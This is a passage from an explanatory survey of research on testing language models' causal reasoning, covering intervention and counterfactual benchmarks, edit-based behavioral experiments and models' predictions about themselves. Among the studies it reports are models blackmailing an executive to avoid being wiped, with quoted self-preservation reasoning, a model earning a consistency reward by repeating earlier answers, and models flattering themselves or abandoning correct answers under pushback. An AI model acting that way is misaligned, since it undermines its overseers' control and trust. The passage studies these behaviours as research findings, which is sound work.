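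Back-door adjustment is impossible because poverty is unrecorded. But the water company plays the same role as the hospital's reminder letter, since it can affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Switching companies lowers the liking for spicy food by 0.05 and raises cholera by 0.02. The effect of liking spicy food is therefore 0.02/(−0.05) = −0.4, meaning that in this story it lowers the chance of cholera by 0.4. The same method works for the hospital, where a letter raises drug-taking from 0.4 to 0.6 and recovery from 0.58 to 0.62. Dividing the 0.04 rise in recovery by the 0.20 rise in drug-taking gives 0.20, the drug's true effect.

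The division relies on an assumption that isn't in the graph, such as that the drug changes everyone's chance of recovery by the same amount. This is one reason for the tester to have the causal model's equations as well as its graph.

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 62% on CLadder, where guessing would give about 50%, and LLaMA, an early Meta model, scored 44%. He et al. note that some recent frontier models come close to a perfect score.

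### Marking each change and each case

A known causal model can also show whether a language model changes the answers it should after an intervention and keeps the others. Kasetty and colleagues asked about each causal relation twice, once in the original graph and once after an intervention. In the chain A→B→C, forcing B to a value stops A from affecting B or C, but B still affects C. The language model should therefore change its answers about A's effects on B and C and keep its answer about B's effect on C.

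Kasetty and colleagues gave a model credit for correctly changing or keeping its answer after an intervention only if its answer about the original graph was also right. Otherwise, a model that wrongly denied both times that B affects C would get credit for correctly reporting no change. Double counterfactual consistency, by comparison, never marks the answer given after the intervention. When the variables were named with random letters, GPT-4-turbo scored between 93% and 100% on every combination of graph and intervention. GPT-3.5 scored between 36% and 87%, and Llama 2 7B between 16% and 69%.

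They also tested what happens when an intervention conflicts with something the model has probably learned. Altitude affects temperature, for example, but not if someone sets the temperature from outside. GPT-4 always got the two-variable version of this problem right. GPT-4-turbo scored 80% and GPT-4o 93%, a little below their scores with random letters, but with only 15 sets of names per problem, the differences could be noise. Both did worst, at 73%, when the graph contained an invented link, such as age causing temperature. A model that did not accept the invented link would be marked wrong even if it reasoned about interventions perfectly.

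GPT-4-turbo already scored close to full marks on this test in 2024, so the test can show little about newer models. Numerical problems such as Potash's are harder, but five of the seven 2026 models he tested solved them correctly.

Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, argue that a correct overall probability is not enough when judging answers about whether a cause is necessary or sufficient. They used an earlier version of the party story, in which each guest gets between 1 and 12 sweets. Anna is happy with at least 4 and Bill with at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10. The question is whether Anna's happiness was necessary for Dave's.

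There are 1,728 ways to hand out sweets to these three guests. Anna and Dave are both happy in 891 of them, and in 567 of those Dave would not have been happy if Anna had not been. The probability of necessity is therefore 567/891, or about 0.64. Suppose a model labels Anna's happiness as necessary in all 324 cases where it was not, and as unnecessary in 324 of the cases where it was. The errors cancel, so the model's answers also give a probability of 567/891, although 648 of the 891 answers are wrong.

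Hüyük and colleagues count the errors case by case instead, which gives this model a necessity inconsistency rate of 648/1,728, or 0.375. They calculate the same rate for sufficiency and for two related measures that cover the remaining cases, then average the four rates. Despite its name, the inconsistency rate measures disagreement with the reference.

They also used the reference to train Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, on problems about breast cancer treatment, faults in power lines and school arithmetic. Training on both factual and counterfactual questions roughly halved its average inconsistency rate. But when they tested it on a different effect of the same cause, the rate rose to between 1.1 and 1.8 times the original, depending on the training method. A good score on familiar relationships was therefore poor evidence that the model could handle new ones. Later models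 have also beaten these scores, and OpenAI's o1 solved the harder party problem that Maasch and colleagues built.

### Giving credit for equivalent formulas

An answer key can also mark a correct formula wrong because it is written differently. DoVerifier, the grading program that He and colleagues built on do-calculus, avoids this. In their main example the key is P(F | do(B)), but the model has written P(F | do(C), do(A), do(B), D). Under the graph, forcing A or C makes no difference to F, and observing D tells us nothing about F once B has been forced. The longer formula therefore reduces to the key in three steps:

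- P(F | do(A), do(B), do(C), D) = P(F | do(A), do(B), do(C)), by rule 1
- = P(F | do(B), do(C)), by rule 3
- = P(F | do(B)), by rule 3

On CLadder, the program searches for derivations of up to 20 steps. If it reaches the key, the two formulas are certainly equal under that graph. If it doesn't, the formula is probably wrong, but a longer derivation might exist.

He and colleagues compared three ways of grading formulas that four small models wrote for CLadder questions. The first required an exact match, the second used GPT-4o to judge whether the formulas were equivalent, and the third used DoVerifier.

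| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | Share of rejected formulas recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% | 37% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 80% | 58% | 84% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% | 17% |

The last column shows the share of formulas rejected by exact matching that DoVerifier accepted. This share was small for the two models trained to follow instructions, which usually wrote formulas in the expected form. GPT-4o was an unreliable judge. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it accepted 66% of the formulas although 88% matched the answer key exactly, so it must have rejected many formulas that were identical to the right answer.

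DoVerifier covers less than do-calculus itself. As He and colleagues define it, the search handles single probabilities such as P(Y | do(X), Z) but cannot express a sum over groups, so it could not derive the back-door formula that gives 0.70 for the hospital. Most of the formulas it recovered needed only a swap between do(X) and X, where the graph allowed it.

### Taking away the familiar names

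A model can get the right answer to a CLadder question without using the numbers or the graph, if the story is about smoking and cancer. Yu and Zhou tested for this by replacing the variable names with X₁, X₂ and so on while leaving the probabilities and the correct answer unchanged. A model that worked from the causal structure would do equally well on both versions.

They gave 1,500 questions to five models with between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

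| Type of question | Original accuracy | After renaming | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing (all types) | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Doing: average effect of X on Y | 72.0% | 61.3% | 10.7 |
| Doing: bias from selecting on a common effect | 58.5% | 50.8% | 7.7 |
| Doing: which variables to adjust for | 53.1% | 48.3% | 4.8 |
| Imagining (all types) | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

Accuracy fell most on questions about average effects. Yu and Zhou attribute this to memorisation, since these questions ask whether one thing causes another, and a model could have memorised that kind of claim from its training text. The effect of renaming also varied by subject. Accuracy fell by 21 points in stories about vaccines and 12 in stories about smoking, but rose by 9 in stories about water. Renaming made almost no difference when the original stories already used invented words.

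Memorised claims probably explain part of the loss, but two other causes are also likely. The first is that average-effect questions had the most accuracy to lose. The models were already guessing on the questions about seeing, so renaming could hardly make them worse. They were also close to guessing on the stories with invented words, which weakens that comparison too.

The second is that renaming damaged some of the questions. One original question is whether taking a drug increases the chance of freckles, given the rates of freckles among patients who were and were not assigned the drug. In the renamed version, freckles are X₃ in the facts but X₂ in the question, and X₂ already stands for something else. Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer and became much less confident, which was reasonable because the question no longer matched the facts. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar, but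 argue that it can't explain why the losses are concentrated in certain question types and subjects.

The models also had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, with no written reasoning. Under that restriction, nine larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, averaged 64% on the original questions about interventions and lost 6.7 points after renaming. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost 3.2 points. So the results are evidence about a model's first guess. The near-perfect CLadder scores that He and colleagues mention suggest some frontier models can do much better.

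Familiar names can also mislead a model. If it answers the cholera question from general knowledge, it will have no basis for saying that spicy food protects anyone. A tester who specifies the causal model can write some stories that agree with common knowledge and others that contradict it, then compare the scores. If every story agreed with common knowledge, a model could score well while ignoring the prompt.

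### Rewriting a story after one change

People usually describe hypotheticals in ordinary prose, without probabilities. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, tests models on 2,377 short scenarios, each of which the model has to rewrite as if one event had been different. In one scenario, steel with a very high carbon content forms a brittle structure, so the alloy fractures during forging. When asked to rewrite this as if the alloy had not fractured, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the steel a suitable carbon content. Under an intervention on the fracture, the carbon content should have stayed high, because intervening on an effect does not change its causes.

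A scenario can have more than one correct rewrite, so each comes with a list of facts that must stay the same and a list of facts that must change. The grader also checks that words such as "because" and "despite" still make sense and, where relevant, that quantities move in the right direction and background conditions stay fixed. A rewrite passes only if it meets every criterion.

| Model | Rewrites that passed |
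| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4% |
| Gemma 27B | 48.5% |
| Four other open-weight models | 34% to 44% |

The three frontier models, current in spring 2026, averaged 53.94%. Their scores are too close to rank them with confidence. Across all the models, the most common error was changing something the intervention could not have affected.

The true pass rates may be higher than reported. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the rewrites, and Raghavan and colleagues compared its verdicts on 100 of them with the majority view of three people. Claude passed 48 and the people passed 67. Claude and the majority disagreed on 23 rewrites, and in 21 of those cases Claude rejected a rewrite that the people accepted. Raghavan and colleagues defend the stricter grading on the grounds that some cases depended on chemistry or grammar that the human graders may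 not have known well.

Whether some answers count as errors also depends on how one reads the request. "What would have happened had the alloy not fractured?" can be read as a request to imagine better steel. Raghavan and colleagues asked for every rewrite in three wordings and got similar scores, which they take as evidence that the models did not misunderstand. But none of the wordings mentioned an outside force that prevented the fracture, so all three had the same ambiguity. Changing the request to "suppose a clamp had held the alloy together" would test whether the models can keep the carbon content unchanged when the intervention is explicit.

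A reasonable person might dispute some of the judgements in the answer keys. In one scenario, Alonso is bad at backgammon but wins because he rolls good dice. Claude had to rewrite the story as if he had been good at the game and lost. It gave him bad dice, which explains the loss, but the key requires the dice to stay good. A tester who defines the causal model can settle such cases, but won't necessarily settle them well.

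### Why real-world answers need real-world numbers

A model could pass all these tests and still give bad advice about a real hospital, because the tests supply the facts. Plečko and colleagues warned that a model with the right causal arrows can still answer questions about interventions incorrectly if its observed probabilities are wrong. Their argument extends the theorem that separates seeing from doing, because it shows that these answers require observed probabilities as well as causal assumptions. For example, knowing that severity affects both treatment and recovery is not enough to work out how many patients would recover with the drug.

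Their test measures only the observed probabilities. It has 169 tasks based on US data about subjects such as health, work and crime. A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the data, and 0 means they are no better than an uninformed strategy. For yes-or-no questions, the uninformed strategies are roughly to answer 50% for everyone or to treat the more common outcome as certain. If 10% of people in every group have a disease, answering 0% for everyone is off by 10 points. A model that answers 15% is off by 5 points, half as much, so it scores 50.

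When Plečko and colleagues asked directly for probabilities, the best open-weight model averaged 41 on the simpler tasks and 33 on tasks that specified two to five facts about a person. Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did better than the open-weight models on a selection of the harder tasks. But giving everyone the national average would have scored 46 on that selection, and measured against that baseline, every model they tested would score close to zero. Web search did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero without search.

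The theoretical argument is sound, but a model's answers can be right without a guarantee. The earlier model that put severe illness at 30% would answer 0.78 for recovery if everyone takes the drug and 0.58 if nobody does, instead of 0.70 and 0.50. Both answers are wrong, but they still differ by 0.20, which is the drug's correct effect. The model would get the effect wrong if the drug helped severely ill patients more than others. A model could also have been trained on the results of a randomised trial, in which case it might give the drug's effect correctly without any information about who usually takes it.

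A language model's errors about a population matter more for some questions than for others. To find out how much they matter, a tester would have to ask the same model about both the observed rates and the effects of interventions, then compare its answers about the interventions with the results of real trials.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Many questions about interventions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted, have no trial to compare answers with and no causal model that everyone accepts. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that one good answer to the smartphone question might focus on the spread of mobile internet and another on how people would arrange to meet, and neither is a reference for judging the other. A tester who requires a known causal model seems to have to give up on such questions, although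 they may be the ones people most want help with.

Wang and colleagues collected 220 such questions and scored the answers in two ways. For the process score, GPT-5.4 breaks an answer into claims, draws an arrow wherever the answer presents one claim as leading to another, and checks whether the text supports each arrow. For the rubric score, it compares the answer with a list of requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, explaining important mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

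GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. The other four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored between 52 and 56. Every model's process score was higher on questions about science and technology than on questions about history and society. We would expect this if stable physical laws make causal claims easier to support.

The low-scoring answers give some evidence about conflicts with learned facts. Wang and colleagues found that some answers scoring below 60 departed from the premise, for example by bringing back real-world features that the premise had ruled out. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30% to 39% of the other models'. A more common fault was a missing or unsupported causal step, which appeared in about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers and at least 60% of nearly every other model's.

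These scores partly address the objection. Final scores from pairs of human graders had a correlation of 0.94, and the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs. People can therefore agree on what a good answer must include without agreeing on what would have happened. Similarly, the lists of facts in *CoBe* specify what an intervention can and cannot change and leave the rest to the model.

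But the process score measures only whether an answer's own text supports its causal claims, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a false answer can score well if it is well explained. The rubric brings in outside knowledge, but it doesn't specify the direction or size of every effect. One answer might predict that teenagers without smartphones would be lonelier and another that they would be less lonely, and both could get full marks.

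## The case for changing the input and measuring what the model does

Suppose the hospital wants a language model to recommend who should get the drug. Someone asks the model whether it would still recommend the drug for a certain patient if her record described her illness as mild instead of severe, and it answers that it would not. To check this, the tester gives the model the original record, then the same record with that one line changed, and compares the recommendations. If they are the same, the answer was wrong, even if it agreed with everything else the model wrote about the case.

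A tester can give a model the same record twice with only one line changed. Medicine has no equivalent experiment, because nobody can treat the same patient both ways. If the model chooses its words without randomness, any difference between the two outputs is the effect of the changed line in that one case. Otherwise, the tester runs each version many times and compares how often each answer appears. Neither method relies on the model to describe its own reasoning accurately. Both measure how the model responds to the change, so they can't show whether a drug named in the record works.

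### How well models predict their own behavior

The extra runs are worthwhile only if models often describe their own behavior wrongly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured this with nine behavioral evaluations, on topics such as bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. One evaluation records, for each of many academic subjects, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, but its actual rate varied.

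The study tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, some of them both with and without reasoning. The average correlation between the rates models predicted for their own behavior and the measured rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions of how AI agents in general would behave on those questions did just as well, at 0.28. The measured behavior of the other models was a better predictor, at 0.53. Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves, putting their own rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent.

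These correlations show whether a model can identify which situations make it behave worse, but they reveal little about whether it can estimate how badly it behaves overall. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that 75% of the models tested overestimated their own altruism. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "response-behavior gap" for the difference between a model's answers and its actions as an agent, and notes that people have such a gap too.

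These results don't count against a model's answers to the hospital battery, because a model could be wrong about its own behavior and still answer correctly about patients. But a tester who wants to know what a model will do with a changed record should change the record and measure the output, rather than ask the model to predict it.

### Finding what an answer depends on

This is simplest to try on a puzzle with a known proof, because the proof shows what each step should depend on. In one of Nakamura's logic puzzles, GPT-4o wrote that since bunpuses are belnuses and Rex is a bunpus, Rex is a belnus. The test checks whether a step depends on a premise by replacing a word in the premise and comparing only the step's conclusion, such as "Rex is a belnus", before and after the change.

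On 50 puzzles, 79% of the dependencies that the test reported were real, and it found 82% of the real ones. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.81. Self-consistency, which runs the same puzzle several times and checks whether the steps stay the same, scored 0.34. But it was a weak baseline, because a step that never varies doesn't show which premises it depends on. Simply comparing the text before and after replacing a premise scored 0.79, so nearly all of the advantage came from changing the premises rather than from reading the steps more carefully.

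Nakamura also reports that 66% of the correctly solved puzzles had a step that did not change when a premise it needed was changed, and calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning". The label is misleading because a perfect reasoner would not have changed the step either. All 33 cases involve a premise that introduces an individual, such as "Rex is a bunpus". The test renames bunpuses everywhere at once, so in the new puzzle Rex is a zqbunpus, all zqbunpuses are belnuses, and Rex is still a belnus. Nakamura acknowledges this limitation, which affected 49 of the 50 puzzles for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

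Renaming bunpuses in only one premise breaks the argument, so the conclusion should change. Adding this version raised the share of real dependencies found to 90%. It also changed later steps that didn't use the premise directly, so Nakamura had to filter those out. The final F1 score was 0.82, hardly better than before.

In ordinary conversations there is no proof to consult. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for the causes of odd behavior by trying edits. It works in four steps:

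- It collects 30 replies from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
- Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviors that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to recognise the behavior in a single reply.
- Opus then proposes possible causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the system collects 30 new replies and counts the behavior again, using the same question.
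- A judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user's script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplied a random fraction by max, rounded down and added min. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 replies, typically as 2 to 9. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies was wrong. Removing the rest of the script made almost no difference, which ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. The names "upper" and "lower" produced the error 57% of the time, so names that suggest the limits of a range caused the error.

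An edit can also show that a model's stated reason is wrong. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and its written reasoning cited the show's fame. The show was first on the list. When it was moved to the end, the model chose it 4 times out of 30.

To turn these experiments into a test, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it changes the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changes the rate by 15 points or less. They discard the edits in between. With 30 replies per version, the standard error of a difference can be as high as 13 points, so discarding these edits removes many results that chance could explain.

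They also filter the edits in three ways. The first filter drops vague explanations, such as a claim that several story elements together lead the model to choose a certain name. The second checks reproducibility. An agent that sees only a description of the edit writes its own version and reruns the experiment, and it gets the same result for about 90% of edits. The third removes edits that changed more than one thing, to avoid confounding, and again keeps about 90%. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after filtering and class balancing. These claims are cleaner than average, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model's behavior has a single, simple cause.

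### How much the output ought to change

Measuring a change doesn't show that it was the right one. In the version of the hospital example where fewer mildly ill patients recover with the drug, the correct answer falls from 0.70 to 0.55. A model whose answer falls only to 0.64 has responded to the new number but is still wrong.

Sometimes the tester can design the change so that the right response is obvious. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models that grade other models' work. Each medical conversation in the test had a criterion for a good reply, such as naming a suitable drug and its starting dose. Mistral-7B wrote one reply meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have passed the first and failed the second. It did both in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

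They then kept the reply the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of replies written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. Some of these failures may come from flaws in the test data rather than in the judge. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the replies and the reversed criteria, and Bagaria and colleagues checked them only qualitatively. A reply meant to break a criterion might have met it, and a reversed criterion might not be the exact opposite of the original. For example, if "names the correct dose" became "names an incorrect dose", a reply that mentioned no dose would rightly fail both.

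Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also a small model from 2024. The result is weak evidence about the much stronger models that graded answers in *CoBe* and *The Illusion of What If*, but checking them with the same reversals would take little effort.

When a change would have wider effects, the tester needs a fuller account of what those effects should be. Suppose a tester changes a job applicant's gender in a CV by altering the name and pronouns. If gender has also affected the applicant's education and work experience, the edited CV still lists the original history, which might have been different for an applicant of another gender. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by writing the causal model first. In its CV example, gender affects an applicant's quality only through variables such as education and experience.

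The equations and some random noise set each applicant's characteristics. GPT-4o turns these into a personal statement, using invented personal details and a template based on a real statement. To change the applicant's gender, Toker and colleagues keep the noise, personal details and template the same, recalculate everything that gender affects, and have GPT-4o write the statement again without randomness. They built similar examples from nurses' interviews about workplace violence and patients' descriptions of their symptoms.

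The effect of the change on a model that grades applicants is the difference between its outputs for the two texts:

effect = f(new text) − f(original text)

where f gives the model's probability for each possible verdict. Toker and colleagues use these effects to test methods that explain a model's decisions. Many such methods give importance scores on an arbitrary scale, so their main new measure, order-faithfulness, looks only at ranking. Suppose changing an applicant's education raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.30 and changing her age raises it by 0.05. A method that scores education 8 and age 2 has ranked them correctly, and one that scores them 2 and 8 has not. Order-faithfulness is the share of these comparisons that a method gets right, over many pairs of changes and all the possible verdicts.

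The best method scored 0.74 at explaining individual decisions and 0.85 at ranking characteristics by overall importance. It searches a set of existing texts for one that already has the changed characteristic and is otherwise similar. Having a language model edit the original text scored 0.49 on individual decisions, about what guessing would achieve. This editing approach had done best on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, where people wrote the reference edits. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person would edit a short text, which is different from working out what a causal model implies.

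They also found that GPT-4o responded weakly to some demographic changes, which they attribute to training against bias. For CVs, changing age shifted its probabilities by a total of 0.36, compared with 0.91 in the causal model. But for nurses' interviews, changing race shifted them by 0.72, compared with 0.48 in the causal model. GPT-4o was not trained on these datasets, so there was no reason to expect its responses to match the invented equations. The figures also don't isolate its reaction to age or race itself, because the new texts can differ in anything those characteristics affect.

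### Edits that a model ignores or corrects

The main difficulty with this approach is that a model may ignore or correct an unnatural edit. The tester would then conclude that the edited part didn't matter, even though a more natural version of the same change would have had a large effect. The risk is greatest when the tester edits the model's own written reasoning, because the new sentence may be one the model would never have written at that point.

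In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a story in which an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it at 5pm and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers tested four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and added a sentence of doubt or ethical concern partway through the reasoning. Some of the added sentences were handwritten, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." Others came from a different model, or from the same model's reasoning in another run. All three kinds had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail.

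They then had the model continue from the same point many times and picked continuations that expressed the intended idea. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether. A language model's next word depends only on the text before it, so pasting in a sentence has the same effect as the model writing it. The difference must therefore come from the sentences themselves. A doubt that fits the plan under discussion seems to change the plan, while a general remark may not.

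The models ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones. But the immediate plan changed about as often with both, 65% and 67% of the time, so ignored edits are only part of the explanation. After many of the handwritten sentences, the models presumably changed direction briefly and then returned to their original plan.

Deleting a sentence can fail in a similar way, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and the final decision hardly changed without them. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect on the decision. With only one resampling, all types of sentence had looked about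 equally important.

An edit can also contradict the text around it. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), two small Qwen models acted as agents that handled log files. After a model wrote its plan, the experimenters changed a file's status in the plan from locked to unlocked. The agents never moved the file, although they did when it really was unlocked. One edited plan read "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)" and still described another file as the only unlocked one, so the edit had changed a fact but left the conclusions drawn from it. For Qwen3-8B, the edit made the command to move the file more than 60 times as likely, but another command remained the most likely. A tester who looked only at the agents' actions would have missed this effect.

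More thorough edits can change what a system does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a robot controller that writes out its reasoning before it moves. When the instruction contained an error, replacing the controller's reasoning with a version that matched the correct instruction restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the error. When the instruction was correct, putting the error in the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points.

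A model that detects an edit might also infer that it is being tested and change its behavior. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested detection in four open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models did no better than chance at detecting edits to their reasoning, and usually only slightly better than chance when warned that someone might have edited it. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but they could almost never find a paraphrased or deleted step. Suspicion of a test is therefore unlikely to explain most failed edits to these models' reasoning. But a model can return to its earlier plan without detecting the edit, and the study could not include proprietary frontier models, because outsiders can't edit their reasoning.

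### Predicting the result without running it

Measuring each change takes extra runs, and no tester can try every edit, so it would help to predict which ones matter. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 one of Gemma's conversations and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change Gemma's behavior. Given one edit that had an effect and one that did not, Opus would rate the first as more likely about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well. Three tools that read Gemma's activations did not improve the predictions.

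Without special training, models were bad at predicting such effects on themselves. In one experiment, researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and asked the model whether removing the hint would change its reply. Qwen3-8B nearly always answered yes, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on tens of thousands of edits whose effects had been measured. On new cases from CHIVE, both models became about as good as Opus at predicting their own behavior. But the training doesn't seem to have given them special insight into themselves. When Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

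Explanations are a different matter from yes-or-no predictions, and there is good evidence that they can help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar case, with and without its explanation. The cases came mostly from real records that differed in at most two characteristics, which avoids many of the problems with unnatural edits. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

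gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.80, for example, the gain is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. All 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

These results seem to conflict with those of Karvonen and colleagues, who found that untrained models' explanations of odd behavior did not help predict the effects of edits. They suggest the difference lies in the tasks. A decision about heart disease depends on a short list of characteristics that the model can name, such as age and chest pain, but a model that misreads a function because of its input names may be unable to give a useful explanation.

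Even on the simpler decisions, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

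## Can a model pass the consistency checks without causal understanding?

A model can do well on the hospital battery even if its answers never change under interventions. Suppose it answers 0.60 whenever it is asked what share of patients recover, whoever the patients are and whatever the hospital does to them. It answers 0.40 for the share who do not recover and 0.50 for the share who are severely ill.

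### An answerer that never changes its answer

These answers are within the bounds from the consistency axiom, both under do(X=1) and under do(X=0). They also satisfy do-calculus, because each of its rules equates two probabilities of the same outcome under different conditions, and this answerer ignores the conditions. Rule 1 becomes 0.60 = 0.60 with or without a reminder letter. Rule 2 becomes 0.60 = 0.60 for severely ill patients who choose the drug and those who are forced to take it. Rule 3 becomes 0.50 = 0.50 for severity. Back-door adjustment works too, since the average of a constant is the same constant:

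0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60

The answers are consistent with each other because they describe a possible hospital, one where nothing affects recovery. Its last equation is Y = 1 if U₃ < 0.6, otherwise 0. This hospital satisfies every rule that follows from the original graph, because an arrow from the drug to recovery allows an effect without requiring one.

Only the answer to the counterfactual question has to change. If nothing affects recovery, a patient who did not recover without the drug would not have recovered with it, so the answer should be 0. With that change, the constant answerer does better than the two confused ones.

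| | Constant | Fully confused | Partly confused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks passed | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Mean residual | 0.038 | 0.084 | 0.061 |
| Passed among the three checks that use only the answers | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The model fails two checks, both of which rely on information other than its own answers. One uses the table in the prompt, which gives a recovery rate of 0.50 for severely ill patients on the drug. The other uses the drug's effect on overall recovery, which it should raise by 0.20. If the model also answered 0.60 to the counterfactual question, it would fail a third check, but its mean residual would still be the lowest of the three, at 0.052. The version that answers 0 to that question would pass every check in a battery that supplied the graph but no numbers.

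### Copied answers and false causal models

A language model has three ways to pass the consistency checks without getting the causes right. It can leave every answer unchanged, copy its earlier answers, or take all its answers from a causal model that is coherent but false.

Image-editing programs show how a trained system might come to ignore interventions. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (Wu, McConnell and Iriondo, 2024) points out that a program rewarded in training only for reproducing the original picture can ignore the instruction about what to change. In the extreme case, it would return every picture untouched. Like the unchanging program that Monteiro and colleagues tested, it would get perfect scores for composition and reversibility, two of the three axiom measures, while being "completely useless" for counterfactuals.

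Less extreme programs can mislead a tester in the same way. Wu and colleagues changed the thickness or brightness of handwritten digits, a task where a computer can work out the correct altered picture. An earlier program had a composition error of exactly zero, and theirs had a small one. But measured against the correct pictures, the earlier program's error was about four times as large as theirs. Their program did score better on the effectiveness measure, which requires a change.

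A model that can see its earlier answers can pass a consistency check by copying them. Lin and colleagues found that using double counterfactual consistency as a training reward improved accuracy on altered school maths problems slightly more than filtering out inconsistent answers did. But they had to stop training early to keep the model from earning the reward by repeating its first answer.

To study what goes wrong otherwise, they trained Llama 3.2 3B for longer than usual and analysed one of its responses. In the puzzle, Sherry is 25, Sydney is twice her age, and Randolph is five years older than Sydney. Randolph reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and otherwise his age counts as 0. The right answer is therefore 0, but the model answered 55. It then changed the rule so that Randolph would give a random number if he did not meet the condition, and answered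 that his age could not be determined. It was then supposed to undo the change, but it restated the new rule in different words and this time answered 55.

The response passes the check even though its first answer was wrong and it never reversed the change. Copying is a plausible explanation, since the same rule produced two different answers and the last one was the answer that earned the reward. But this is a single response from a small model that was deliberately overtrained. The model had also written, wrongly, that Randolph met the condition. If he did, 55 would be the right answer to the last question, so the model may have reached 55 by repeating that mistake rather than by copying its earlier answer.

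A false causal model can produce agreement without any copying. The hospital with its arrow reversed is one example, and *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) discusses another. Countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. In one model that fits the data reasonably well, each extra unit of chocolate adds two laureates per 10 million people. An answerer that used this model would predict four more laureates per 10 million from two extra units, and fewer if a country banned chocolate, without contradicting itself. In a more sensible model, wealth increases both, and a chocolate ban would make no difference to the number of laureates. False lists of effects like this are easy to produce, because Jahn and Janzing proved that any complete list of effects in one causal order fits some linear model.

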